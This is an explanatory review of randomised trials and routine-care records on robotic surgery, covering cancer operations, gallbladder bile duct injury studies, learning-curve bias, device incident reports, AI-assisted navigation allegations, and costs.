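The robot's clearest advantage came early. In *Robot assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy versus open radical retropubic prostatectomy*, Yaxley, Coughlin and colleagues (2016) reported adverse events during the operation in 2% of men who had robotic surgery and 8% of those who had open surgery. Complications afterwards affected 4% and 9% respectively, a difference just short of statistical significance. They advised men to choose an experienced surgeon they trusted rather than a particular technique. In the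 two-year report, Coughlin and colleagues attributed the robot's benefits largely to "its minimally invasive nature".

A second trial of robotic against open surgery, in São Paulo, appeared eight years after Brisbane's first results. Moretti and Reis (2024), in *Robotic versus open radical Prostatectomy*, suggest that men may regain sexual and urinary function slightly earlier after robotic surgery, but that open surgery can match it on cancer control and later quality of life. They also note that randomising patients is hard once robots are widespread.

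Kapoor and Kumar (2023), in *A Randomized Controlled Study of Robot-Assisted versus 3D Laparoscopic Radical Prostatectomy*, randomised 60 men in Delhi to robotic surgery or to keyhole surgery with a three-dimensional camera. This comparison is more revealing because both groups had small incisions and both surgical teams could see depth, so any difference should come mainly from the robot's instruments and controls. After six months, 70% of the robotic group and 53% of the keyhole group were continent, potent and free of cancer, with no complications and clear surgical margins. With only 30 men in each group, the confidence interval for that 17-point gap runs from about 8 points in favour of keyhole surgery to 41 in favour of the robot, though a trial several times larger could settle the question.

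### Bladder and pancreas removal

RAZOR compared robotic and open bladder removal for cancer at 15 American hospitals. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a treatment is worse than the standard by more than a margin chosen in advance. UroToday's *A Prospective, Multicenter, Randomized Trial of Open Versus Robotic Radical Cystectomy* (2017) gives the margin as 15 percentage points in two-year survival without progression.

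medwireNews reports that the rates were 72.3% among 150 robotic patients and 71.6% among 152 open patients, which met the criterion. A margin of 15 points is generous, though. The robotic group's rate could have been about 57% before it counted as inferior, and the data are still compatible with robotic surgery being worse by 9 points. The three-year results are reassuring, at 68.4% for the robotic group and 65.4% for the open group, according to *Optimizing surgical outcomes in bladder cancer patients undergoing radical cystectomy*.

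After removing a bladder, the surgeon has to create a new route for urine. In RAZOR, surgeons did this outside the body even in the robotic group, which required a larger incision and probably reduced any advantage in recovery. In iROC, the later British trial, they did it inside the body with the robot.

iROC randomised 338 patients at nine hospitals between 2017 and 2020. Catto, Khetrapal and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of robot assisted radical cystectomy with intracorporeal urinary diversion*, found that the robotic group spent about two more of the first 90 days alive and out of hospital. They call the clinical importance of this gain uncertain. After a median of 18 months, cancer had returned in 18% of the robotic group and 16% of the open group, and about 14% of each group had died.

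The differences in complications may matter more to patients than the two days. *Robot-Assisted Radical Cystectomy with Intracorporeal Urinary Diversion*, a review from October 2026, reports blood clots in 1.9% of the robotic group and 8.3% of the open group, and wound complications in 5.6% and 16.0% respectively. The small incisions could explain both differences, because smaller wounds tend to have fewer complications and patients who can get out of bed sooner are less prone to clots.

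Results are similar for removal of the head of the pancreas, which is among the most dangerous abdominal operations. STITCHES's *Robotic pancreatoduodenectomy is as safe as open surgery and speeds recovery* (2026) summarises a pooled analysis of four randomised trials with 745 patients in seven countries. Major complications occurred in 34% of patients after robotic surgery and 32% after open surgery, and patients recovered about two days faster after robotic surgery. The reviewers had concerns about bias in three of the four trials. All 25 hospitals did many of these operations, so the results may not hold in hospitals with less experience.

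### Rectal cancer and the comparison with keyhole surgery

The rectum lies deep in the bony pelvis, close to nerves that control the bladder and sexual function. Straight keyhole instruments are awkward in that space, especially in men, who have a narrower pelvis. Rectal surgery should therefore be one of the operations where wristed instruments are most likely to help.

ROLARR tested this on 471 patients at 29 hospitals in ten countries. Its main outcome was conversion, when the surgeon had to switch from small incisions to opening the abdomen. *Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer*, another October 2026 review, gives an odds ratio for conversion of 0.61, with a confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.21. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so the result is compatible with the robot cutting the odds of conversion by about two-thirds or raising them by about a fifth.

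ROLARR was too small to show that the robot makes no difference, though people often cite it as evidence of that. The researchers had expected surgeons to convert 25% of keyhole operations to open surgery, and hoped the robot would halve that rate. Keyhole surgeons had improved since the studies behind that figure, and they converted only 12.2% of operations. With a rate that low, the trial had little chance of detecting an improvement.

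Pooling the trials does show a difference in conversion to open surgery. Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão (2026), in *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026*, cite a meta-analysis of 15 randomised trials in which conversion was about half as likely with the robot (risk ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.38 to 0.74). ROLARR's ratio of 0.66 falls within that interval. The meta-analysis showed no significant difference in infections, urinary retention or leaks where the surgeon had rejoined the bowel. Muafa and Balkam (2026), in *Robotic-assisted versus laparoscopic surgery for colorectal resection in oncologic surgery*, point out that earlier meta-analyses used overlapping sets of trials, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

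Avoiding conversion spares the patient a large wound, but the main purpose of the operation is to remove the cancer. REAL was the first trial designed to test whether the robot makes cancer less likely to return in or near the pelvis. The trial randomised 1,240 patients with cancer of the middle or lower rectum at 11 Chinese hospitals and analysed 1,171 of them.

The early results favoured the robot. According to BJS Academy's *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery for middle and low rectal cancer (REAL)* (2023), pathologists found cancer at the edge of the removed tissue in 4.0% of patients who had robotic surgery and 7.2% of those who had keyhole surgery. Complications after surgery affected 16.2% of the robotic group and 23.1% of the keyhole group. The commentator called this the "first real evidence that the robot beats the laparoscope".

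The long-term results followed in 2025. ESCP's *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026) reports that cancer returned in or near the pelvis within three years in 1.6% of the robotic group and 4.0% of the keyhole group, or about one fewer recurrence for every 42 patients. More of the robotic group were also alive and free of cancer (87.2% against 83.4%). Robotic patients reported better urinary, sexual and bowel function at three and six months, and some of those advantages lasted a year.

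This is the strongest evidence that a surgical robot itself benefits patients, because both groups had small incisions. Pathologists examined the tissue without knowing which operation the patient had had, and a median follow-up of 43 months is long enough to catch many recurrences. But the percentages correspond to only about 9 recurrences in the robotic group and 23 in the other, and a few more in the robotic group could have made the difference non-significant. Overall survival was 94.7% with the robot and 93.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

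No other trial has yet confirmed the cancer result. COLRAR, a smaller Korean trial with 295 patients, stopped early because too few people joined. STITCHES's *Robot matches laparoscopy for rectal cancer survival* (2026) reports that about 92% of patients in each group were alive after five years. Local control may have been better with the robot in patients who had already had chemotherapy and radiotherapy, but this subgroup analysis was unplanned. COLRAR was too small to confirm or refute a difference as small as the one in REAL.

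Silva-Vaz and colleagues conclude that robotic surgery is now the preferred keyhole method for these cancers in hospitals with enough expertise, and that good ordinary keyhole surgery is still appropriate elsewhere. That seems reasonable, although a trial like REAL outside China would make the case much stronger.

### Hernia repair and cost

Hernia repair needs less precision and is done in a less cramped space, and the robot seems to add little. *Robotic surgery*, a review covering several specialties, reports that randomised trials of groin and abdominal wall hernias found no benefit around the time of surgery. Robotic repairs took longer and cost more than keyhole operations.

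Robotic rectal surgery also costs more. *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* reports an average difference of $1,132 per patient in ROLARR, excluding the cost of buying and maintaining the robot. Silva-Vaz and colleagues cite a Spanish study, ROBOCOSTES, in which robotic rectal surgery cost about €920 more but gave patients enough extra healthy life for the researchers to judge it good value. The extra cost is harder to justify for hernia repair, where the trials have not found a benefit.

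None of the trials above involved removing a gallbladder. For the woman with the inflamed gallbladder, the usual alternative to robotic surgery is keyhole surgery, so a trial showing that robotic surgery has better results than open surgery would be of little use to her surgeon.

### The warning from cervical cancer

Surgery through small incisions is not always better than open surgery. Surgeons treat early cervical cancer with a radical hysterectomy, which removes the uterus and surrounding tissue. By 2018 American surgeons were doing most of these operations through small incisions, because patients recovered faster and non-randomised studies had found no loss of survival.

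The LACC trial randomised 631 women with cervical cancer at 33 hospitals to open surgery or minimally invasive surgery, either ordinary keyhole or robotic. After four and a half years, 96.5% of the open group and 86.0% of the minimally invasive group were alive without a recurrence, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The researchers stopped the trial early because of this difference. In the final analysis, overall survival was 96.2% after open surgery and 90.6% after minimally invasive surgery, according to Houston Methodist's *Pivotal cervical cancer study finds open surgery superior to minimally invasive techniques*.

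In Healio's *Minimally invasive hysterectomy yields worse outcomes than open surgery in cervical cancer* (2022), Pedro Ramirez, who led the trial, said the result had greatly surprised his team. Guidelines changed in favour of open surgery, and many surgeons went back to it. The earlier studies had probably misled surgeons because they choose which patients to operate on through small incisions, and may have chosen women with smaller tumours.

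LACC is much weaker evidence about robots in particular. The ASCO Post's *Phase III Trial of Minimally Invasive vs Open Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy* reports that only 15.6% of the minimally invasive group, about 50 women, had robotic surgery. Results were similar with and without the robot, but a rate of 86% among 50 women would have a confidence interval of roughly 73% to 94%. The trial could therefore have missed a noticeable difference, in either direction, between robotic and ordinary keyhole surgery.

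Nobody is sure why the minimally invasive group did worse. One possible explanation is that tumour cells escape into the abdomen when the surgeon cuts through the top of the vagina to free the uterus. If so, a change of technique might help, but better instruments alone would not.

The American ROCC trial is testing this. Surgeons in the robotic group seal off the tumour before making that cut, according to TrialX's *A Trial of Robotic Versus Open Hysterectomy Surgery in Cervix Cancer*. *ROCC/GOG-3043* (Leitao and Walker, 2025) gives the main outcome as survival without disease at three years. OCRA's *A Trial of Robotic Versus Open Hysterectomy Surgery in Cervix Cancer* lists a target of 840 women and a completion date of August 2028.

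RACC, a European trial, has randomised 900 women with cervical cancer to robotic or open surgery and published its first results in October 2026. Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026) reports complications during surgery in 5.7% of the robotic group and 10.0% of the open group. Most of these were minor. About a third of each group had a complication within 30 days, and overall recovery was similar. The researchers are still following the women for recurrences, and they warn against using these early results to judge whether robotic surgery is safe for treating the cancer.

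If LACC had reported only the first month, minimally invasive surgery might well have looked like the better choice. Any trial of robotic cancer surgery that measures only blood loss, hospital stay and early complications could mislead in the same way.

### How learning curves bias a trial

Surgeons get better at an operation with practice, so a trial that compares a new technique with an old one may be comparing learners with experts. In *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR*, Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues (2018) explain that this can bias the result against the new technique.

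Suppose surgeons convert 12% of conventional keyhole operations to open surgery. With the robot, they convert 14% while they are learning and 6% once they are experienced. If learners do half of the robotic operations in a trial, the robotic group's rate will be 10%. The trial will show an improvement of 2 percentage points, although experienced surgeons would achieve 6.

Something like this may have happened in ROLARR. Surgeons could join after ten robotic rectal operations, and the typical patient's surgeon had done 91 keyhole operations of this kind but only 50 robotic ones. When the researchers adjusted for experience, the robot's advantage appeared to grow with the number of robotic operations the surgeon had already done. This was a secondary analysis and the pattern could be due to chance, but it fits the results of REAL, which admitted only surgeons who had completed their learning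 curve.

The opposite bias is also possible. Surgeons who have spent years learning to use a robot may be better than average at any kind of surgery, or may have lost some of their keyhole skills. Silva-Vaz and colleagues acknowledge that the rectal trials compare expert surgeons using each technique, and that nobody can fully separate the effect of the surgeon from that of the equipment.

REAL measured the results of robotic surgery by practised surgeons at busy hospitals, whereas many of the surgeons in ROLARR were still learning to use the robot. A hospital buying its first robot will therefore probably get results closer to ROLARR's for the first few years.

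### Blinding, funding and changing machines

Surgeons always know which operation they are doing, and patients usually know which one they had. This knowledge can affect any outcome that involves judgement. In iROC, for example, staff who expected robotic patients to recover quickly might have sent them home a day sooner, which would have raised the main outcome without any real difference in health. Deaths and confirmed recurrences are much less open to this bias. The pathologists in REAL and RAZOR did not know which treatment each patient had received, and neither did the people who analysed the data in the Brisbane trial.

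Manufacturers have helped pay for some of this research. Intuitive supplied disposable equipment for iROC's robotic group but had no part in the design or analysis, according to The ASCO Post's *Robotic surgery improves perioperative outcomes vs open radical cystectomy*. The company's foundation also helped fund RACC, but the trial's first report described the robot's benefits as limited, so the funding does not seem to have produced a favourable result. A cancer charity funded the Brisbane trial.

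Surgical robots also change faster than trials can test them. The Brisbane and ROLARR patients had their operations by the end of 2014 or soon after, and iROC stopped recruiting in January 2020. Surgeons now have the da Vinci 5, with optional force feedback, and rival robots such as Hugo and Versius. Silva-Vaz and colleagues cite early comparisons in which patients did about as well with Hugo as with keyhole surgery. Results from older da Vinci models probably apply in part to the newer robots, because these also have wristed instruments and a three-dimensional view, but the trials do not show that every robot is equally good.

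### Touch and autonomy in these trials

The trials are overlooked evidence about the role of touch in surgery. REAL's researchers had published their early results by January 2023, more than a year before the da Vinci 5 reached the American market, so their robots almost certainly gave no force feedback. The surgeons using them could feel less than the keyhole surgeons, but less often left cancer at the edge of the tissue they removed. In the Brisbane trial, open surgeons, who could touch the tissue directly, did no better at preserving continence than surgeons using a robot.

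The robot took away the feel of the tissue and added wristed instruments, steadiness and depth perception, and each trial measured only the net result. The trials therefore don't show that touch is useless, and surgeons might have done better still with touch as well. But for these operations, the robot's other features at least made up for its loss.

Since surgeons controlled the robots, these trials cannot show how well a robot would do alone. Testing that would require comparing a program with surgeons who use the same model of robot on similar patients. If the surgeons' recurrence rate were 1.6%, as in REAL, showing that the program's was no more than 2 percentage points higher would take about 620 patients in each group, by the standard formula for 80% power. Researchers would have to follow the patients for three years.

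Such a trial would also need surgeons ready to take over and finish the operation by hand. In ROLARR, experienced surgeons using the robot switched to open abdominal surgery in about one operation in 12. An autonomous robot would have to detect in time when that switch was needed.

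## Records of robotic surgery in routine use

The randomised trials of surgical robots enrolled at most about 1,200 patients each. Insurance claims, hospital records and incident reports cover millions of operations, including many by surgeons who were still learning, and can reveal harms too rare for a trial to detect. But nobody assigned these patients to a type of surgery at random, so a difference in results may come from differences between the patients or surgeons rather than from the robot.

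Intuitive (2026) reported 11,710 installed da Vinci systems as of June 30, 2026, up from 11,395 three months earlier. It placed 468 systems in that quarter, so about a third presumably replaced older machines. Surgeons performed about 15% more da Vinci operations than in the same quarter of 2025. Between January 2015 and June 2025 they performed an estimated 15.9 million, an average of about 1.5 million a year.

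The sharpest dispute about the safety of robotic surgery is over gallbladder removal. If severe bile duct injuries occur in 0.2% of keyhole operations, a trial would need about 11,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that using the robot doubles that rate. No trial has come close to that size, so the dispute is based on records of routine surgery.

### The Medicare study of gallbladder removal

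In *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2023), Kalata, Thumma and colleagues analysed claims for 1,026,088 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65. The patients had keyhole or robotic gallbladder surgery between 2010 and 2019, when the robotic share of all gallbladder removals rose from 0.1% to 5.2%.

The researchers counted only severe bile duct injuries, those that required a surgeon to join the bile duct to the small intestine within a year. After adjustment for age, other illnesses, diagnosis and similar factors, the rate was 0.7% with the robot and 0.2% with keyhole surgery (relative risk 3.16, confidence interval 2.57 to 3.75). This is about one extra severe injury for every 200 robotic operations. Overall complication rates were almost identical, at 20.5% and 20.6%.

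The records do not clearly show which group had the more difficult operations. Patients who had robotic surgery were more often obese and had slightly more other illnesses. But 34% of them had planned surgery, compared with 15% of keyhole surgery patients, and fewer had an inflamed gallbladder. Claims do not record how severe the inflammation was.

### How selection can make a safe robot look dangerous

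Suppose that experienced surgeons are equally safe with robotic and keyhole surgery, injuring a bile duct in 0.1% of easy operations and 0.5% of difficult ones with either method. Surgeons learning the robot have twice those injury rates. Experienced surgeons do all the keyhole operations, 20% of which are difficult. Learners do half of the robotic operations, and 40% of all robotic operations are difficult.

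| Operations | Keyhole | Robotic, experienced surgeons | Robotic, learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 injuries in 8,000 | 3 in 3,000 | 6 in 3,000 |
| Difficult | 10 in 2,000 | 10 in 2,000 | 20 in 2,000 |
| All | 18 in 10,000 | 13 in 5,000 | 26 in 5,000 |

The robotic groups have 39 injuries in 10,000 operations and the keyhole group has 18, so the robot looks more than twice as dangerous. Comparing operations of similar difficulty removes the effect of patient selection, but the robot still looks 1.5 times as dangerous for both easy and difficult operations, because learners did half the robotic operations. The difference disappears only when the comparison also excludes learners.

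Patients do suffer extra injuries when the surgeon is still learning, which is a reason to train surgeons differently. If the robot caused more injuries no matter who operated, that would be a reason to stop using it for this operation.

### How the researchers tried to correct for selection

Kalata's team used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects which operation a patient gets but has no other connection with the outcome. Theirs was the proportion of gallbladder removals done robotically in the patient's region during the previous year. Patients with gallstones rarely move to be near a surgical robot, so similar patients in different regions have different chances of robotic surgery, somewhat as they would in a trial.

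One statistical model predicted each patient's chance of robotic surgery from the regional share and the patient's recorded characteristics. A second model estimated the risk of injury. It included the difference between the first model's prediction and the operation the patient actually had, as a proxy for unrecorded reasons for choosing the robot, such as severe scarring.

Using this method, the injury rate was 0.4% for robotic surgery and 0.2% for keyhole surgery, a relative risk of 1.88 (1.14 to 2.63). The gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.20 percentage points, so unrecorded differences between patients may explain more than half of the original gap. The method does not account for surgeons' inexperience, because regions where robotic surgery was spreading also had more surgeons learning to do it.

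Dickens (2024), in *Common Bile Duct Injury in Cholecystectomy*, accepted that claims data can provide useful insight but criticised the many limitations of Kalata and colleagues' study. One, which they acknowledge, is that they could not identify keyhole operations that were converted to open surgery. Open operations in their data had an injury rate of 2.9%. If hospitals billed converted operations as open ones, the keyhole group was missing some of its worst cases.

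If 5% of keyhole operations disappeared in this way, 2.9% of those caused an injury, and few robotic operations disappeared, the true keyhole injury rate would be about 0.34%. That would still be well below the robotic rate of 0.7% in the main analysis, but it would nearly close the gap in the instrumental-variable analysis.

Another objection is that surgeons use the robot for more complicated patients. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025), from the same University of Michigan group, used Medicare records up to 2021. The researchers developed a risk score on 60% of the patients and applied it to the other 295,807. Among low-risk patients, the injury rate was 0.47% with the robot and 0.15% with keyhole surgery. Among high-risk patients, the rates were 1.03% and 0.33%. Low-risk patients had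 a higher injury rate with the robot than high-risk patients had with keyhole surgery.

This only partly answers the objection. The score predicts complications and readmissions, which depend on a patient's general health as well as the state of the gallbladder. The data available for building it also included length of stay and number of procedures, both of which a bile duct injury can increase. The relative risks in the three risk groups were 3.14, 3.13 and 3.11. A model in which the robot multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor would produce ratios this similar, so the comparison may not test whether the effect varied.

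Inexperience is a more likely explanation. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* estimates from Medicare data that surgeons need 300 to 450 robotic gallbladder removals to match the injury rate of keyhole surgery. But 87% of the surgeons had done fewer than ten in those data, and the average was only 3.4. They had probably done more on younger patients, but the estimate must still depend heavily on extrapolation. It is more certain that injury rates fall with experience than that surgeons need this many operations.

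### Later studies of bile duct injury

An update on Medicare patients, summarised in Feedbagel's *Robotic Gallbladder Surgery Carries Double the Risk of Bile Duct Injury*, again found more injuries with robotic surgery. The share of operations in that study done with the robot rose from 9.2% in 2020 to 22.4% in 2023. OR Manager's *Robotic-assisted cholecystectomy raises complication risk in acute care despite similar injury rates* (2025) describes a study of commercially insured adults with acute gallbladder disease. Patients who had robotic surgery had more complications and longer hospital stays, but similar rates of bile duct injury.

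Two studies from 2026 favour robotic over conventional cholecystectomy on bile duct injury. The American College of Surgeons' *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (2026) summarises a Mayo Clinic study that adjusted for disease severity and the surgeon's experience. STITCHES's *Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (2026) reports the other, which covers hospital inpatients in Texas.

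| Records | Patients | Injuries with the robot | Injuries with keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, 2010–2019 (Kalata and colleagues) | 1,026,088 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Medicare, 2010–2021 (Mullens and colleagues) | 295,807 | 0.72% | 0.23% |
| Medicare, 2020–2023 (Feedbagel) | 379,970 | More than double the keyhole risk | – |
| Commercial insurance, 2016–2021 (OR Manager) | Over 844,000 | Similar to keyhole | – |
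| Mayo Clinic, 2014–2025 (American College of Surgeons) | 23,513 | 0.65% | 1.02% |
| Texas, 2024 (STITCHES) | 32,740 | 0.03% | 0.08% |

The rates differ so much partly because the studies counted different injuries. The Mayo keyhole rate is about five times Kalata's, probably because it includes minor leaks that heal without major surgery. The Texas rates are very low because they cover only injuries that staff recognised before the patient went home. If robotic patients go home sooner, as they did at the Mayo Clinic, more of their injuries will be found after discharge and missed by such a count. The Texas rates correspond to only about three robotic injuries and 17 keyhole ones, so three more found after discharge would double the robotic rate.

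The Mayo study is the strongest evidence for the robot. It graded inflammation, which claims data leave out, and surgeons there used the robot more often on badly inflamed gallbladders. Among patients with acute cholecystitis, the adjusted odds of injury with the robot were 0.29 times those with keyhole surgery (0.07 to 0.78). But only 23 robotic patients in the whole study had an injury, and a large academic centre may train its surgeons better than most hospitals.

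*Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review from September 2026, reports major injury rates of 0.0–0.1% across 4,000 to 5,000 robotic operations by experienced surgeons. This range may be too low because surgeons with poor results have little reason to publish them.

Injuries have become less common overall as robots have spread. *Contemporary Outcomes of Cholecystectomy* (2026) reports that the combined rate for keyhole and robotic operations fell from 0.19% to 0.12% among Medicare patients between 2011 and 2021. Robotic operations could still be riskier, because improvements in keyhole surgery could easily hide the extra injuries. If surgeons did a tenth of operations by robot and each carried an extra risk of 0.2 percentage points, the combined rate would rise by only 0.02 points.

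Together, the studies suggest that robotic gallbladder removal is riskier than keyhole surgery while surgeons are learning it, but may be as safe or safer once they are experienced. The woman with the inflamed gallbladder therefore has good reason to ask how many of these operations her surgeon has done with the robot. In a white paper, SAGES (2025) calls the evidence mixed and recommends structured training, simulation and competence tests.

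None of these studies shows whether the lack of touch contributed to the injuries. According to Behind the Knife's *Journal Review in Minimally Invasive Surgery*, a podcast for surgeons, the most common injury occurs when the surgeon deliberately cuts the common bile duct after mistaking it for the cystic duct. In keyhole surgery without a robot, surgeons can feel little and also identify the ducts mainly by eye, so unfamiliarity with the robot seems a more likely cause than the loss of touch.

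### Where records and trials agree

Records and trials agree most closely on conversion to open surgery. STITCHES's *Fewer severe complications with robotic emergency surgery* (2026) describes a database of 58,940 older adults who had urgent abdominal operations, 1,832 of them robotic. Surgeons converted 6.2% of the robotic operations and 12.9% of the keyhole ones. The robotic rate was about half the keyhole rate, which is close to the pooled result of the rectal cancer trials, although the operations were different. Hospitals may have reserved the robot for more stable patients or daytime hours, but such selection cannot explain the result of a randomised trial.

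The trials and the routine records agree less on complications. In the largest rectal cancer trial, patients had fewer complications with robotic surgery, but the commercial insurance records show more complications after robotic gallbladder removal. Both results could be right, because the operations were different and the trial's surgeons were all experienced with the robot.

The most serious disagreement between records and a trial was on cervical cancer, where the LACC trial contradicted reassuring non-randomised studies. This is a reason for caution about the Mayo and Texas results as well as Kalata's.

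### Incident reports and kinds of failure

Claims data rarely show what went wrong with a machine, so researchers turn to MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports about medical devices. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used software to extract information from 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period.

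| Kind of failure | Reports | Classed as injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 |
| Damaged tip covers or electrical arcing | 1,111 | 193 |
| Instruments moving unintentionally or not working | 1,078 | 52 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 |
| Other, such as damaged cables | 5,092 | 55 |

Some reports fall into more than one category. Arcing was the most harmful common failure, because current escaping from an instrument can burn tissue. System errors and video problems injured few patients but accounted for 59% of the cases in which the team stopped using the robot and finished the operation another way. A robot that performed surgery by itself would fail in these ways too, so a hospital would still need people who could take over.

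Of the 410 injury reports that the researchers read individually, 62% involved a malfunction and 7% a mistake by the surgeon or staff. By contrast, half of the 86 death reports attributed the death to the inherent risks of surgery, and nearly a third gave no cause.

Users and manufacturers filed another 66,651 reports about da Vinci robots between January 2015 and June 2025, about 420 for every 100,000 operations. These included reports of 55 injuries and three deaths per 100,000 operations. That combined rate of 58 is 30% lower than the rate of about 83 that Alemzadeh and colleagues had calculated, so the robot appears to have become safer.

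That conclusion would be unsound, because these figures are not true rates of harm. What they measure is roughly:

*reports per operation = events per operation × share of events reported*

Nobody knows what share of events is reported, and the share changes. Individual hospitals that tracked their own robots found malfunctions in an average of 3% of operations, but the early MAUDE reports correspond to malfunctions in 0.46%. On those figures, about one malfunction in six reached the database. If that share rose to one in three, the number of reports would double even if the robots malfunctioned no more often.

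Changes in reporting and publicity probably raised the number of reports in 2013. The manufacturer had changed how it reported broken cables in 2012, and the FDA and the news media raised concerns about robotic surgery in early 2013. Total reports reached about 1,000 per 100,000 operations that year, compared with an average of 550 between 2004 and 2011, while reported injuries and deaths stayed about level. The number of operations is also uncertain. Alemzadeh's team used the manufacturer's figures for the United States, while the 15.9 million operations in the later period appear to be a worldwide total.

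The formula also does not account for reports of harm that the robot did not cause. Patients can die from the surgery itself, and a report may show only that a robot was present. The database can therefore help show how robots fail, but not whether robotic surgery is more dangerous than keyhole surgery.

*Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled published case series, in which the number of operations is known, and found instrument malfunctions in 0.4% of operations and injuries from malfunctions in 0.01%. These figures suggest that mechanical failure is a small part of the risk of an operation, although hospitals that publish their results may maintain their robots better than average.

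### Reports about AI-assisted navigation

The same limits apply to reports about AI. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* described injuries in operations that used the TruDi Navigation System. TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head, but it does not move them. Its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in October 2021 that it had added AI to the system, according to the AI Incident Database (2026).

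Two patients who had strokes sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them argues that TruDi may have been safer before its maker added AI. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. Integra and Acclarent both deny that the system caused the injuries.

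Integra's description of the reports is fair, but it does not show that the system was safe. A 2023 FDA recall record describes a fault that made TruDi display the tip of a scraping instrument in the wrong place. The record covers particular instruments and software versions, and does not establish that AI caused the fault or that the fault injured either patient. To find out, investigators would need the recorded positions from each operation and a scan showing where the instrument was.

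The FDA database is poorly suited to finding such cases because, as *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes, one of its 27 main categories of device problem covers both ordinary software and AI. A wrong position on the screen is also a sensing failure, which better hands would not fix. A surgeon may notice that the display does not match the view through the endoscope, but a robot that relied on the display alone would go to the wrong place.

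### Costs and NICE's conditional approval

Hospitals generally pay more for a robotic operation than for a keyhole one. Kalata's team cites a comparison at one hospital, published in 2017, in which gallbladder removal cost $8,870 with the robot and $5,771 without it. *Robotic cholecystectomy benefits high-risk and higher-BMI patients but costs more* (Painter, 2026) summarises a study of surgeons proficient in both techniques. The robot cost more at every level of patient risk, but it reduced conversions and serious complications mainly in difficult cases and heavier patients. In easier cases among leaner patients, outcomes were no better with the robot.

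A difference of about $3,100 is large for such a common operation. The Mayo study implies one fewer bile duct injury for every 273 robotic operations. If the robot caused the whole difference in injury rates, each injury avoided would cost about $850,000 at the older prices, before any savings from treating fewer injuries.

Robotic surgery may be better value for the most difficult gallbladder cases. *Robotic surgery may pay off in complex gallbladder cases* (epocrates, 2026) describes a study of 863 patients at a specialist referral centre, where fewer later bile duct procedures might offset the higher cost of robotic surgery.

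Cost per operation also depends on how often the robot is used. Suppose a robot's purchase and maintenance cost a hospital $450,000 a year. That adds $3,000 to each operation if surgeons do 150 a year with the robot, but $1,000 if they do 450. A hospital therefore has a financial reason to use its robot for routine operations, even those in which it offers little benefit.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on treatments, responded to this uncertainty with conditional approval. *Robot-assisted surgery for soft tissue procedures*, published on April 17, 2025, is an early value assessment, a process for technologies that look promising but lack enough evidence for a full recommendation. NICE approved five systems for soft-tissue surgery and six for orthopaedic surgery, as announced in *Cutting-edge robotic surgery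 gets green light as 11 systems are recommended*. Hospitals can use them while researchers spend three years collecting evidence on cost-effectiveness.

To settle the gallbladder dispute, hospitals would also need to record how difficult each operation was, how many operations the surgeon had done with that robot, and what happened to the patient after discharge.
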